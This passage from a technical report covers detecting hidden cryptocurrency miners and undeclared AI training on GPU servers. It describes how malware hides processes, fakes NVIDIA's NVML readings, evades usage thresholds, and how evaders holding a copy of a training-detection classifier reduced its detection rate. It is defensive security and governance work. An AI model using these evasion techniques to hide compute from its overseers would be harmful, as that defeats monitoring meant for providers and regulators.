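The next step is to compare the machines now running, in every region, with a record of who ordered them. This is the most direct check for stolen credentials, because the attacker's machines appear on the list even if their cost is too small to notice. A server's region, machine type and creating account usually show whether it belongs. The tenant should review accounts as well as servers, since Help Net Security describes an intruder who disguised a new account as a billing tool. Systems that add servers automatically when demand rises will cause false alarms unless they label the machines they start. The comparison does not detect a miner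 on an existing machine, so it does not help in the Ray, ComfyUI, PoeLLM and ROME cases.

### Jobs nobody submitted

On a shared cluster, a scheduler assigns jobs to machines and records who submitted them. Reading this job history would have exposed the ShadowRay 2.0 attack. The attackers' jobs downloaded scripts from a code-hosting site, ran on every machine in the cluster and requested 60% of its processors. Some also contained encoded commands that a person cannot read directly.

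Legitimate jobs do some of these things too. Many download software before they start, and a monitoring tool may need to run on every machine. The quickest way to check a suspicious job is to ask the person listed as its owner. A Ray cluster without a login may not list an owner, which is a good reason to require logins.

A scheduler does not record programs that start outside it. A tenant can find some of these programs by looking for GPUs that are busy when no job is assigned to them, or that have gigabytes of memory in use while the dashboard shows no activity, as on the Ray cluster. The history may also be incomplete. The ComfyUI attacker's scanner deleted the list of past requests after each break-in, so an empty history on a server in daily use is suspicious.

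### Connections to mining pools

A mining program has to fetch work from its pool and send back results, using small, regular messages. Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, ran the standard mining program for Pearl, a new currency, on several rented RTX 3090 cards for about eight hours. The pool accepted 10,683 results, or about 22 a minute.

A provider or tenant can check outgoing connections, and the domain names servers look up, against a list of known mining pools. This works whatever the miner is called and however it got onto the machine, and it needs no access to the GPU. It can catch a miner on a machine with legitimate users and jobs, as the ROME case showed.

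Detecting mining from network traffic should not depend on port numbers, the numbered channels that network services use. The ShadowRay miners used encrypted connections on port 443, the same port as ordinary secure web traffic, although the mining pool's domain name could still appear in the log of names the server looked up. Lists of known pools also have gaps. The ComfyUI malware had the attacker's own server as a second pool, and no public list would include that address until someone reported it.

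Lists of attackers' control servers go out of date even faster. PoeLLM finds its control server by reading four words at fixed places in a poem on GitHub and converting them into a network address. Its operator had changed the words 11 times, sending infected machines to a new server each time. Behaviour stays useful for detection longer. For example, a model server that starts scanning other people's networks needs investigation, whatever address it reports to.

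Connections to mining pools cause fewer false alarms than bills or GPU readings, but a researcher may be studying mining, and some providers allow customers to mine. A connection also doesn't prove that a GPU was involved or that the customer lacked permission.

### Processes and files

Looking inside the server can identify the mining program itself. This is harder than the earlier checks because it requires administrator access to each machine, which the provider normally lacks on virtual machines and bare metal.

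Searching for process names such as "xmrig" catches only careless attackers. The ShadowRay miner ran as "dns-filter", which sounds like a network service. The ComfyUI malware used names resembling those of genuine Linux and NVIDIA driver threads, followed by a code that differed on each machine. A later version copied the name of a service already running on the victim's server. A process's location and behaviour are better evidence than its name. A real kernel thread has no program file behind it, so a process that has both a kernel thread's name and a program file is fake. Programs running from temporary folders and tasks that download a script every 15 minutes are also suspicious, though some legitimate installers do both.

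File and process listings on an infected machine may be false. If it has administrator rights, the ComfyUI malware loads a small library into most programs on the server so that common commands for listing files and processes omit its own. Where it can, it also runs the miner from memory without saving a program file to disk. By examining a copy of the disk on a clean computer, the tenant can find the hidden files but not a miner that exists only in memory. Network traffic and the GPU's power draw are more promising places to look for such a miner.

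Crashes can also be a sign of mining, because rival groups compete for the same servers and kill each other's programs. The ShadowRay scripts stopped programs that used more than 25% of a processor, and some of the attackers ended legitimate work along with rival miners. The newer ComfyUI malware deletes a user's scheduled tasks if any of them contains a mining command or a download that runs automatically. It also switches each GPU to a mode in which only one program can use it at a time, so once the miner has started, the tenant's own jobs fail on a GPU that looks free. Software bugs cause crashes far more often, so a crash is a reason to run the other checks rather than evidence of mining.

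### What mining looks like in GPU readings

A GPU's workload varies during model training because it waits for data, exchanges results with other GPUs and pauses to save a copy of the model. A miner repeats one small calculation for days with almost no data coming in or out, so the GPU's power draw, clock speed and memory traffic can stay nearly constant. Their levels depend on the coin. Mining conventional GPU coins tends to rely heavily on memory, while Pearl's puzzle consists of multiplying matrices, the same operation that AI models use.

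The following table lists measurements from three studies. Utilisation is the share of time that the GPU was running any program, regardless of how hard it was working.

| Work on the GPU | Card | Utilisation | Power | Other readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XMRig mining, Tanana (2024), in *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* | GeForce 3060 | About 92%, varying little | Not given | At least 96% of GPU memory in use |
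| Pearl mining, Basu | RTX 3090 and AMD MI300X | 95–100% | Not given | 2.7–3.7 GB of memory in use; memory bandwidth below 30% |
| Proxy miner, Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026), in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* | L40S | 0% | 87 W | Sent 41 KB/s to the server |
| Simulated inference, Benda and colleagues | L40S | 0% | Below 90 W | Sent 627 KB/s to the server |
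| Simulated training, Benda and colleagues | L40S | 99.7% | 349 W | Reached a steady 66°C |
| Idle, Benda and colleagues | L40S | 0% | 45 W | About 30°C |

The contrast between 87 W and 349 W is not a safe way to tell mining from training, because Benda and colleagues did not run any mining software. Their proxy miner used the same matrix multiplication program as the training test, yet it showed 0% utilisation and drew a quarter of the power. Real miners in the other two studies kept the GPU busy more than 90% of the time, so the proxy was probably holding the GPU open without doing much work. Benda and colleagues call its combination of high clock speed and zero utilisation unlike any legitimate work, but their own inference test showed the same combination.

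Benda and colleagues found that the proxy's power draw varied by only 0.5%, and that it sent about a fifteenth as much data to the server as the inference test did. Basu also describes mining as steady, heavy GPU use with little data moving in or out, and suggests that rental platforms could recognise it that way. Checking for both steady load and low data traffic is therefore more promising than checking for a particular wattage. However, Benda and colleagues ran each workload for only five minutes and did not report how often a detector based on these readings would be wrong.

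Memory use cannot serve as a general test for mining. Tanana's detector relied partly on memory use because his miners nearly filled the card's memory, while legitimate programs used less than 79% on average. Pearl miners used at most 3.7 GB, about 15% of an RTX 3090's memory, so they would look legitimate by that measure.

Tanana is one of the few to report errors as well as successes. His program recognised eight of ten XMRig settings taken from cybersecurity websites, a recall of 80%, and wrongly flagged one of five legitimate programs, the PassMark benchmark. With samples this small, the true recall could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and the true false positive rate anywhere from near zero to above 70%. He used ordinary mining software on one Windows PC and did not test AI training, so the results may not hold in a data centre.

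Even if the figures held, the program would raise 208 alerts in the earlier example fleet of 10 miners and 1,000 honest GPUs, and 200 of them would be false. Like benchmarks, a long scientific simulation that keeps all its data on the GPU would resemble mining, because it would run steadily and exchange little with the server.

Earlier studies reported higher accuracy than Tanana did. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019), an early example of the approach, used hardware performance counters, which are built into a processor and count events inside it. According to Tanana, a team led by Pott detected CPU mining with 96% accuracy in 2023 using counters on the CPU, but these were not enough to detect GPU mining. Adding the GPU's fan speed, temperature, power and utilisation raised detection to 99.86%. Tanana objects that fan speed and temperature also depend on the room and on how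 the card is cooled, so a detector trained on one set of machines might do worse on another.

Another 2023 project, MagTracer, placed a magnetic sensor beside the GPU. Tanana reports a recall above 98% and a false positive rate below 0.7% across 14 GPU models. An intruder who controls the server remotely cannot change what such a sensor reads. However, only the provider could install these sensors, and it would need a great many of them.

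The other detectors get their readings from software on the server, and that software can also be compromised (see "Checking GPU readings against independent measurements"). For example, the REF3364 group replaced NVML with a version that hides GPU activity, according to The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026).

### What a 60% cap does to an alarm

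Many monitoring systems raise an alarm when usage stays above a fixed level, such as 80%. The ShadowRay mining scripts requested 60% of a cluster's processors, which would keep an otherwise idle cluster below that threshold. Lowering the threshold to 50% would catch the miner, but it would also flag a lot of ordinary work.

The cap works less well on a busy machine. Suppose a server that answers customers' questions is 10% busy at night and 70% busy during the day. A miner that takes 60% of its capacity would raise the night figure to 70%, still below the alarm. By day the two would need 130% of the machine's capacity, so the alarm would sound and customers would notice slower answers. A better rule for this server is to watch the lowest reading of each day, because a rise from 10% to 70% is obvious even though neither figure sets off the alarm.

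For GPUs, the most useful check is to compare power draw with the scheduler's record of which cards have jobs. The idle L40S in the telemetry study drew 45 W. If a miner ran the card as hard as the training test for 60% of the time, the average would be about 227 W, which would not trigger an alarm set at 300 W. But an alarm set at 60 W for cards with no job assigned would easily catch the miner, because those cards should draw close to 45 W. This rule doesn't help while the tenant's own job is running, because that job would account for the high power draw.

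Not every attacker limits CPU usage. Lumelsky and Elbaz also saw several compromised clusters at 99% CPU usage, which a simple threshold would catch. A threshold is still worth having, but a lack of alerts doesn't prove that a machine is clean.

Limiting or varying the load also weakens detectors that look for steady use. Both miners that Tanana's program missed had loads that fluctuated between 60% and 90%. Tanana leaves open whether his method could detect a miner running alongside a game or an AI training job.

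### What mining earns and what it costs

In 2022 the cloud security company Sysdig estimated that cryptojacking cost victims about $53 for every dollar attackers mined. Rental prices and coin values have both changed since then, so the ratio needs recalculating.

Kryptex's *NVIDIA H100 80GB HBM3* puts an H100's profit from mining the best-paying coin each day at $706 over the past year, or $1.93 a day. Renting the same GPU at the October price of $2.74 an hour costs $65.76 a day, so the victim pays about $34 for each dollar mined. At the median advertised price of $3.53 an hour given by EconoTimes, the victim pays about $44.

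Kryptex subtracts the cost of electricity, which a thief does not pay. An H100 running at its maximum of 700 W all day uses 16.8 kilowatt-hours, or about $1.70 at 10 cents each. Adding that back would raise the thief's income to roughly $3.60 a day and lower the ratio to about $18. The income figure also comes from a copy of the page made in June, four months before the rental price. These numbers therefore support only a range of $18 to $44. That is lower than Sysdig's estimate, but the conclusion is the same. Mining conventional coins on a rented H100 loses money for anyone who pays the rent, so a provider that finds it should suspect stolen access first.

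Pearl briefly changed this. According to Basu, in May 2026 an H100 could earn 2.15 coins an hour, worth $1.63 at 76 cents each, while the cheapest rentals cost about $1.50 an hour. The table compares this with the other cases.

| Case | Rental cost | Mining income | Cost per dollar mined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig's estimate, 2022 | Not given | Not given | $53 |
| H100, best conventional coin, price paid in October 2026 | $65.76 a day | $1.93 a day after electricity | $34 |
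| H100, Pearl, cheapest rental in May 2026 | $1.50 an hour | $1.63 an hour | $0.92 |
| H100, Pearl, median price on the marketplace Vast.ai | $4.18 an hour | $1.63 an hour | $2.56 |
| RTX 3090s, Pearl, Basu's own test | $5.70 in total | $0.95 in total | $6.00 |

The Pearl income for the H100 comes from a model, and Basu's test on RTX 3090 cards earned much less than the model predicted for those cards. The test cost $5.70 in rent and earned about 1.25 coins, worth 95 cents at the price in the table. The preprint records a larger loss because parts of it use a lower coin price. In May, the coin's price rose from 30 cents to $1.70 and fell back to 61 cents within ten days. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026) reports that an RTX 5090's daily income halved to $17.19 as more miners joined.

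For a while, some people could make a profit by renting a GPU legitimately and mining on it. Basu found that after the mining software became public, the share of budget GPUs in use on Vast.ai rose from 57% to 94% and their prices rose by 38%. Other demand for AI hardware may explain part of the increase. Most of the 8,012 miners he classified by speed seemed to have consumer cards, and fewer than 4% had a speed typical of an H100 or better. If a provider of cheap consumer GPUs detects mining, the miner may therefore be a paying customer, and the provider should check whether its terms forbid mining before treating the case as a break-in.

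The owner of a marketplace machine also has a motive to mine. At the end of May, the median rent for an RTX 5090 on Vast.ai was $1.20 an hour, or $28.80 a day. An owner who secretly mined Pearl on a rented card could have earned up to $17.19 more a day, an increase of about 60%, at the customer's expense. The customer would see the changing speeds described in the discussion of undisclosed sharing, but readings taken through the owner's driver might not show the miner.

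## Checking GPU readings against independent measurements

A tenant or provider who suspects a hidden miner usually looks first at nvidia-smi or a dashboard. Both normally get their figures from NVML, a library stored as a single file on a Linux server. Someone who replaces that file can choose the power, temperature and utilisation shown by every program that loads it. The nvidia-smi program itself is unchanged, so checking it for modifications won't detect the tampering.

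Adding more monitoring tools may not help. DCGM, NVIDIA's monitoring software for data centres, also takes most of its readings through NVML, and many commercial dashboards get theirs from DCGM. A provider's tools may therefore agree only because they all repeat the same false reading.

### What a false library can and cannot hide

The REF3364 attackers exploited this in 2026. According to The Hacker News, they installed miners on Linux servers through an exposed part of Ray, then hid the GPU activity with a modified NVML and a rootkit. Lumelsky and Elbaz found that the earlier ShadowRay 2.0 attackers had hidden their GPU use only from Ray. A tenant could therefore notice that Ray's dashboard disagreed with the GPU's memory readings. With a modified NVML, those two sources could agree and both be wrong.

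A fake library changes only the reported figures, not the GPU's current draw, its heat output, or how quickly it finishes someone else's program. A rootkit can also hide processes and files, and one that runs inside the operating system's kernel may alter what the driver reports. Neither the library nor the rootkit can change the reading on a meter outside the server.

If a server stores the password to its BMC or to the provider's monitoring system, an intruder on that server may be able to tamper with those systems too. Wiz's *Cryptomining campaign exploiting exposed Ray AI infrastructure* describes the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers searching the clusters they entered for cloud and database credentials.

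### The cross-checks in order

The easiest check is to compare the hash of the server's NVML file with the hash of NVIDIA's copy. The tenant notes the driver version, downloads the same driver package on another computer, and hashes both files. A container tenant can usually do this too, because the host passes its copy of the library into the container. The hashes can differ without tampering if the server's owner installed a different build of the driver. A match doesn't rule out tampering, because the server's own operating system reads the file, and a kernel rootkit can return false contents.

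Starting the server from a clean image avoids that problem. The provider, or a bare-metal tenant, boots a trusted copy of the operating system with a fresh driver instead of starting from the server's own disk. The investigator can then hash the suspect file and read the GPU's power without the intruder's software running. A restart wipes anything held only in memory, so it should wait until someone has saved the evidence (see "Confirming a compromise and returning the machine to service").

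The provider can check the power without stopping the server. The BMC reads the server's power supplies, and a rack meter measures the current before it reaches the server. Nearly all the electricity a server uses leaves it as heat, so the provider can also make a rougher estimate from how much the cooling air warms as it passes through. If half a cubic metre of air passes through a server every second, a load of 7.8 kW warms the air by about 13°C and a load of 4.7 kW by about 8°C. Fans speed up as the GPUs get hotter, so the provider needs to know the airflow as well as the temperatures.

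Traffic counts from the network switch help interpret a high power reading. A server that has no scheduled job but draws several kilowatts for days while sending almost no traffic fits the pattern of cryptocurrency mining.

Finally, the tenant can rerun the benchmarks saved on the first day. A miner sharing the GPU slows some of them more than others. Pearl miners use little memory bandwidth, so they might barely affect a memory test while slowing a matrix multiplication a lot. Mining a coin that relies on memory could have the opposite effect. The tenant should therefore run both tests and time them with a clock outside the server.

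The figures below are typical values, and the data sheet for a particular meter should take precedence.

| Check | How often | Typical accuracy | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the NVML file | On demand | Exact, if the operating system returns the real file | Anyone with root; a container tenant, for the copy it receives |
| Reading from a clean image | Only with the server out of service, then about once a second | Within about 5% for power | Provider; bare-metal tenant |
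| BMC power reading | Every few seconds to once a minute | Within a few per cent | Provider; a tenant with a BMC login |
| Rack meter | Every second to every five minutes | Within about 1% for a good meter | Provider; an outside verifier that installs its own |
| Heat in the cooling system | Every few minutes, with a delay | Within about 10% at best | Provider |
| Switch traffic counts | Every one to five minutes | Close to exact | Provider; some cloud tenants, for their own traffic |
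| Known job | On demand, for a few minutes | Within a few per cent between runs | Anyone who can run a program on the GPU |

Readings from two sources are comparable only if they cover the same period. A training job's power draw can change from one second to the next, so even on a healthy server, a single nvidia-smi reading may differ widely from a rack meter's five-minute average.

### A server that reports 1.2 kW

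Suppose nvidia-smi on a server with eight H100s reports 150 W for each GPU, or 1.2 kW in total, and the scheduler lists no jobs, but the rack meter shows the server drawing 7.8 kW. Some of the 6.6 kW difference goes to the processors, fans, switches and network cards, and some is lost as heat in the power supplies, so mining would not account for all of it.

The provider measured those other parts when the server was new. They drew 2 kW when idle and 3.5 kW with the processors and fans working hard. Subtracting the higher figure avoids blaming a miner for power that the rest of the server might have used:

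7.8 kW − 1.2 kW − 3.5 kW = 3.1 kW

At least 3.1 kW is unexplained, or about 390 W per GPU. If the meter is right, the GPUs drew an average of at least 540 W each, more than three times the reported figure.

Before drawing that conclusion, the provider should test the meter by shutting the server down. If the reading stays high, the meter is also counting another machine. If the provider then starts the server from a clean image with no jobs and the reading settles near 3.2 kW, software on the original disk was probably responsible. If the reading is still near 7.8 kW, that would suggest a faulty component or altered firmware.

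### The smallest miner a power check can find

The gap in that example is too large for measurement error to explain, but a single miner on one GPU is harder to detect. An H100 going from 150 W to its maximum of 700 W adds 550 W to the server's total. A miner limited to 60% of that increase adds 330 W. The ShadowRay scripts set a similar 60% limit on processors.

The table gives estimates of how large an increase the errors could hide. In the busy case, seven GPUs are training at 700 W each and nvidia-smi reports that the eighth is free.

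| | All eight GPUs free | Seven GPUs training |
|---|---|---|
| Reported GPU power | 1.2 kW | 5.05 kW |
| Expected power for the rest of the server | 2 kW | 3.5 kW |
| Error in the GPU readings (5%) | 60 W | 253 W |
| Error in the estimate for the rest (10%) | 200 W | 350 W |
| Error in the rack meter (1%) | 32 W | 86 W |
| All three errors in the same direction | About 290 W | About 690 W |

On the free server, a miner at full speed stands out clearly, while the limited miner's power draw only just exceeds the possible error. On the busy server, both could go unnoticed. Errors usually cancel to some extent, though. If the three errors are independent, their combined size on the busy server is nearer 440 W, which is small enough to detect the full-speed miner but not the limited one.

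In both cases, the largest error comes from the estimate for the rest of the server, so a more expensive meter would make little difference. Comparing the server with its own history works better, because a meter that reads 1% high today probably read 1% high last month. The provider can also check the total when the whole server should be idle, which removes the uncertainty about the training jobs. Sharing one meter among several servers increases the error. With four idle servers on one meter, the estimate for their non-GPU parts could be wrong by 800 W, more than a single GPU can draw.

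### Tests timed from outside the server

A tenant without access to the provider's meter can still measure how quickly the GPU works. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes four tests for cases where neither the server nor the GPU's firmware can be trusted. A computer that the tester controls sends the GPU a problem, checks the answer, and times the reply on its own clock. Other work on the GPU should delay the answer, whatever NVML reports.

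1. The hash puzzle makes the GPU guess inputs until one produces a hash below a set target. Each attempt fills 1 MB of memory, so the puzzle keeps both the computing cores and the memory busy.
2. The delay puzzle makes the GPU square a large number again and again. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra cores cannot shorten the chain, and the tester can check the final answer quickly with a short proof.
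3. The matrix puzzle makes the GPU's tensor cores multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns until a hash of the result meets a target.
4. The memory test puts a large block of random data in the GPU's memory, and later asks, at a random moment, for a hash that requires that data. If another program has pushed the data out into the server's main memory, the reply takes longer.

The first two tests ran on a T4, an older data-centre GPU, and the other two on an H100. In the hash puzzle, a language model using about 9 GB delayed the answers more than one using 2 GB. The delay puzzle also slowed when a model was running, and its times varied much less than the hash puzzle's. On the H100, larger models slowed the matrix puzzle more. None of these experiments used a miner.

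In the hash and matrix puzzles, luck affects every answer. If a GPU makes R guesses a second and each succeeds with probability p, the average time is 1/(R × p), but individual times vary so much that their standard deviation equals the average. A single slow answer is therefore no evidence. The tester adds up the times for n puzzles and raises an alarm if the total exceeds

χ²/(2λ) + n × t₀

Here λ is the lowest acceptable number of solutions per second, t₀ is the usual network delay per puzzle, and χ² comes from the chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom.

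Monfared and colleagues recommend using at least 20 puzzles. If the tester sets λ to a healthy GPU's normal speed and accepts a 5% false positive rate, the formula puts the alarm at 39% above the expected total. The test would then catch a miner that doubled the solving time about 92% of the time, but one that lengthened it by a quarter only about 28% of the time. Catching the second miner 80% of the time would take roughly 120 puzzles. These are the best results the method allows, because they assume that a healthy GPU's speed never changes. The team did not measure false positives or missed cases, and left choosing alarm levels for particular GPUs to later work.

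The memory test gave the clearest result. With a 60 GB block on an H100, reply times for data in the GPU's own memory and data in the server's main memory differed by more than 350 milliseconds over 550 measurements. The difference was still visible when the team ran the test remotely, and when the server had accessed the data just beforehand. In another experiment, a 72-billion-parameter language model needed so much memory that part of the block spilled into main memory, and the replies slowed.

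A 60 GB block leaves about 20 GB free on an 80 GB card, and a program that fits into that space may not move the block. Pearl miners would fit easily, so this test would probably miss them. It is better suited to finding large AI models, or miners that fill most of the card, like the one Tanana tested. The matrix puzzle seems better suited to finding Pearl miners, because the two would compete for the same kind of computation.

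In ten-minute runs alongside a language model, the hash, delay and matrix puzzles ran continuously, drew extra power and took up memory. The hash and delay puzzles noticeably slowed the model. The memory test ran at random intervals of up to two minutes, or about once a minute on average, and had a negligible effect on power and speed. But it takes up 60 GB of memory, which a tenant who needs the whole GPU for a model can't spare, so it makes more sense on a GPU that is supposed to be free or during a break between jobs.

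A more serious gap is that a provider could send the problem to a different GPU. The team proposes using small rounding differences in GPU arithmetic to tie the answers to a GPU model, but two GPUs of the same model round in the same way. A provider with a spare H100 could therefore answer on that card while the tenant's H100 mined cryptocurrency. The team acknowledges this limitation and calls the measurements indicators, not proofs.

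Unlike attestation, the tests give some indication of how busy the GPU is. Monfared and colleagues point out that even the H100 has no protected usage log. If GPUs signed their power and utilisation readings, much of this checking would be unnecessary (see "Detecting undeclared AI training and other hidden workloads").

### Magnetic sensors

MagTracer, the detector described earlier, picks up the magnetic field that changing currents in the card produce. At the error rates Rui Xiao and colleagues reported when they introduced it in 2023, a provider with the example fleet of 10 miners and 1,000 honest GPUs would find nearly all the miners and get at most about seven false alerts. More than half of the alerts would be real, compared with about one in seven for the first detector in that example.

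Those error rates may not hold in a rack, where eight GPUs sit close together and a sensor beside one may also detect its neighbours. The provider would have to install and power the sensors, and retrain the detector when it bought new GPU models. A meter for each server is cheaper and has several other uses, so magnetic sensors are best suited to a few high-stakes machines. An outside verifier could also use them on a provider's servers if it had access to the data hall and could seal the sensors in place.

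### NVIDIA's fleet service

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced an optional monitoring service for companies that run many GPUs. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to send readings to a dashboard NVIDIA hosts. NVIDIA said the agent would only read data and could not change a GPU's settings, and that the company planned to publish the source code.

The service could help a provider spot one server that behaves differently from hundreds of similar ones. Because it stores the data elsewhere, an intruder on the server can't edit earlier readings. But the agent still collects each new reading on the server, so a modified NVML or kernel could falsify it before it leaves the machine. The provider should therefore still compare the dashboard with its rack meters.

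### Dashboards open to strangers

Monitoring software can also expose information about a server's GPUs. DCGM Exporter is an NVIDIA tool that publishes GPU readings for other programs to collect. The security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers whose exporter anyone on the internet could read, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). In four scans between March and May 2026, these servers listed more than 12,000 GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organisations. The GPUs included B300, H200 and H100 cards as well as consumer RTX 4090s and 5090s. The United States had the most (5,274), followed by Romania (2,054) and China (1,967).

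The readings include each GPU's model, unique identifier, utilisation, memory use and power draw. A cryptojacker could use them to find powerful cards that are usually idle. The servers required no login and sent the readings unencrypted, so someone between a server and the provider's dashboard could also change the figures in transit.

Lava then found that strangers could crash the exporter. About a quarter of the exposed servers also offered debugging pages that stay open for as long as the visitor asks. Enough simultaneous requests could use up the exporter's memory, stop it, and slow other work on the server. Lava first blamed the servers' owners for turning the pages on, but then saw the same behaviour in NVIDIA's unmodified official version. NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity 8.2 out of 10 and published a security bulletin on 28 July 2026. It has since released a fix, according to Cybernews'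 *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*.

Neither article describes a real attack that used the flaw. The flaw still matters for detecting miners, because many alarms respond only to high readings, and a crashed exporter sends no readings. The provider should set a separate alarm for missing data and check the rack meter when it goes off. Most of these alarms will have ordinary causes, such as a software update or a network fault.

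It is often unclear who is responsible for the exposure. Some of the servers were in commercial GPU clouds, including Lambda, Northern Data, DigitalOcean and Voltage Park. Voltage Park had 71 exposed DCGM Exporters and told Lava that its customers had set up all of them. Yakir Kadkoda, Lava's chief technology officer, told Cybernews that customers often don't know what they are inheriting or exposing when they rent a GPU server.

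Lava also found 12,096 servers that exposed a more general tool, Node Exporter, along with readings from their high-speed network cards. These included the cards' firmware versions, and some servers also revealed their operating system and start-up firmware versions. An attacker could use these details to find machines with known flaws. A tenant can check its own server by trying to open the GPU exporter's usual port, 9400, from an outside computer. If a page of readings appears, the tenant should restrict that port to the monitoring system.

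## Detecting undeclared AI training and other hidden workloads

The readings that reveal a cryptominer can also help distinguish a GPU that is training an AI model from one that is running a finished model to answer requests (inference). A provider or outside verifier can compare these readings with the workload the user declared, without looking at the user's code or data.

### Who hides work, and from whom

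A tenant may hide training from its provider to get around its contract or a legal duty to report large training runs. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. To avoid such a rule, a tenant can describe the training as something else or divide it among several providers so that none of them sees a reportable amount.

If an operator hides training from a regulator, it owns the servers, controls all their software, and can leave GPUs off the list it gives the regulator. The tenant and the operator can also be closely linked. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the most advanced AI research takes place at the largest cloud companies or in partnership with them.

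An intruder on a GPU server may hide work from both the tenant and the provider. They can run an AI model and use or sell its answers instead of mining cryptocurrency. Security companies call the theft of AI access LLMjacking.

### How a classifier reaches a verdict

A workload classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples which readings go with which kind of work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built one that works in four steps:

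1. It reads nine NVML figures from each GPU once a second. They are core utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the connection to the server. Collecting them does not measurably slow the GPU.
2. It cuts the readings into overlapping windows. In the main version each window lasts 30 seconds, and a new one starts every 15 seconds.
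3. It turns each window into 166 numbers, called features. Most are simple statistics, such as the average and spread of the power draw. Others describe change over time, such as how regularly the power rises and falls.
4. It predicts a class with a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that each sort the window by a series of thresholds and then vote. One forest decides whether the work is AI at all. If it is, another decides between training and inference.

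The forest classifier that separates training from inference uses only patterns over time and ignores absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed. A level normal for inference on a B200 could indicate full-speed training on a smaller card, so a classifier trained on absolute levels would learn more about the hardware than the workload.

### Why training and inference leave different traces

A training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model processes data and makes predictions. A backward pass then works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error, and the GPU applies the changes. The backward pass takes about twice as many calculations as the forward pass, so training on a given text takes about three times as many calculations as running the model on it.

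The GPU has to keep the planned changes to the parameters, as well as the forward pass's intermediate results until the backward pass has used them. Memory use typically climbs at the start of a training job and then levels off. Power rises and falls with each step, and dips during the pauses described earlier.

Language model inference has two phases. The GPU first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of computation, and then generates the answer one token at a time, which depends more on memory speed. On a public service, power draw tends to follow user demand.

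Training and inference can look alike in a single snapshot. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 inference set-ups on an H100 NVL and measured how many calculations each made per byte of data moved from memory. In 101 of them (35%), the ratio fell within the range typical of training. Inference was especially hard to distinguish from training while the model was reading a long prompt.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that the extra energy is the one trace a cheater cannot remove, because a model that skips the backward pass does not learn. The physics is sound, but the extra energy is less useful to a monitor than it seems. The factor of three holds only for the same amount of text, and the monitor does not know how much text the GPU has processed. A large inference service can easily use more energy than a small training run.

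### Accuracy on undisguised work

The classifier's data came from 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop RTX 4050 to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference, and 185 were idle GPUs or other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and mining. Nearly half the training runs (421) were disguised. The runs totaled about 65 hours, an average of less than three minutes each.

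The classifier detected whether a GPU was training with 98.2% accuracy, 98.9% recall and a 3.06% false positive rate. Shortening the window to five seconds barely reduced its performance.

The classifier stayed accurate on GPU models it had not been trained on. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for every model. It made no mistakes on eight of the nine and scored at least 99.4% on the B200. A classifier trained on a single data-centre model was more than 90% accurate on other data-centre cards, but one trained on a single consumer card often did worse than chance on them. A provider should therefore collect its examples from several kinds of data-centre GPU.

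The near-perfect scores on new hardware are probably partly due to the choice of test jobs. Many jobs ran on several GPU models, so the classifier had usually seen the same job on a different card. When Rahman and Tajdari instead left a whole undisguised workload out of training, average accuracy was 97.6%.

The largest gap in the test is ordinary cloud use. The set includes no inference services with many simultaneous users and no business data processing, which are common in real data centres and could easily cause false alarms. No run used more than one server, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. The classifier has not been tested on a training run that lasts for weeks across thousands of GPUs. Such a run may be easier to detect because its GPUs have to keep exchanging data.

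### Detection rates for disguised training

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised disguises and retrained the classifier against them. The table gives the share of disguised training that each version of the classifier detected. Ranges cover the results for the different disguises in a round.

| Round | Classifier trained only on undisguised work | Retrained classifier, facing a disguise it had not seen |
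|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 72–100% | 100% |
| 5, evader has a copy of the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

Once the classifier had trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. Detection rates for unseen disguises matter more in practice, because a real evader will not supply examples. These rates averaged 95.2% when the evader had no copy of the classifier, and 92.2% with the fifth round included. The rate was below 90% for five of the 20 families of disguise, and the lowest was 42.6%.

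In the fifth round, an evader with a copy of the classifier could cut its detection rate to 6% before the classifier was retrained. A provider should therefore keep the classifier as secret as its passwords and limit how much customers can learn from the classifier's verdicts.

Training on several GPUs was much harder to hide, with detection at 99.6% or above for every family. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to NVLink traffic, but none of their nine readings measures it, so the classifier must be picking up side effects, such as the rhythm of the power draw as GPUs wait for data.

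A power meter on the rack adds useful evidence because it also captures power used outside the GPU, which NVML doesn't report. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop with an RTX 5080 and measured its power at the wall. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer drew 68 to 80 W more than NVML reported for the GPU. During some of the disguised runs, the gap grew to between 180 and 230 W because the disguise kept the CPU busy.

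### What the error rates mean for 10,000 jobs

Undeclared training is probably rare, like the miners in the earlier example fleet, so most alerts may again be false. Suppose customers have declared 10,000 jobs as something other than training, and 100 of these declarations are false. With a recall of 98.9% and a false positive rate of 3.06%, the classifier would flag about 99 of the 100 falsely declared jobs and about 303 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about a quarter of its alerts would be correct.

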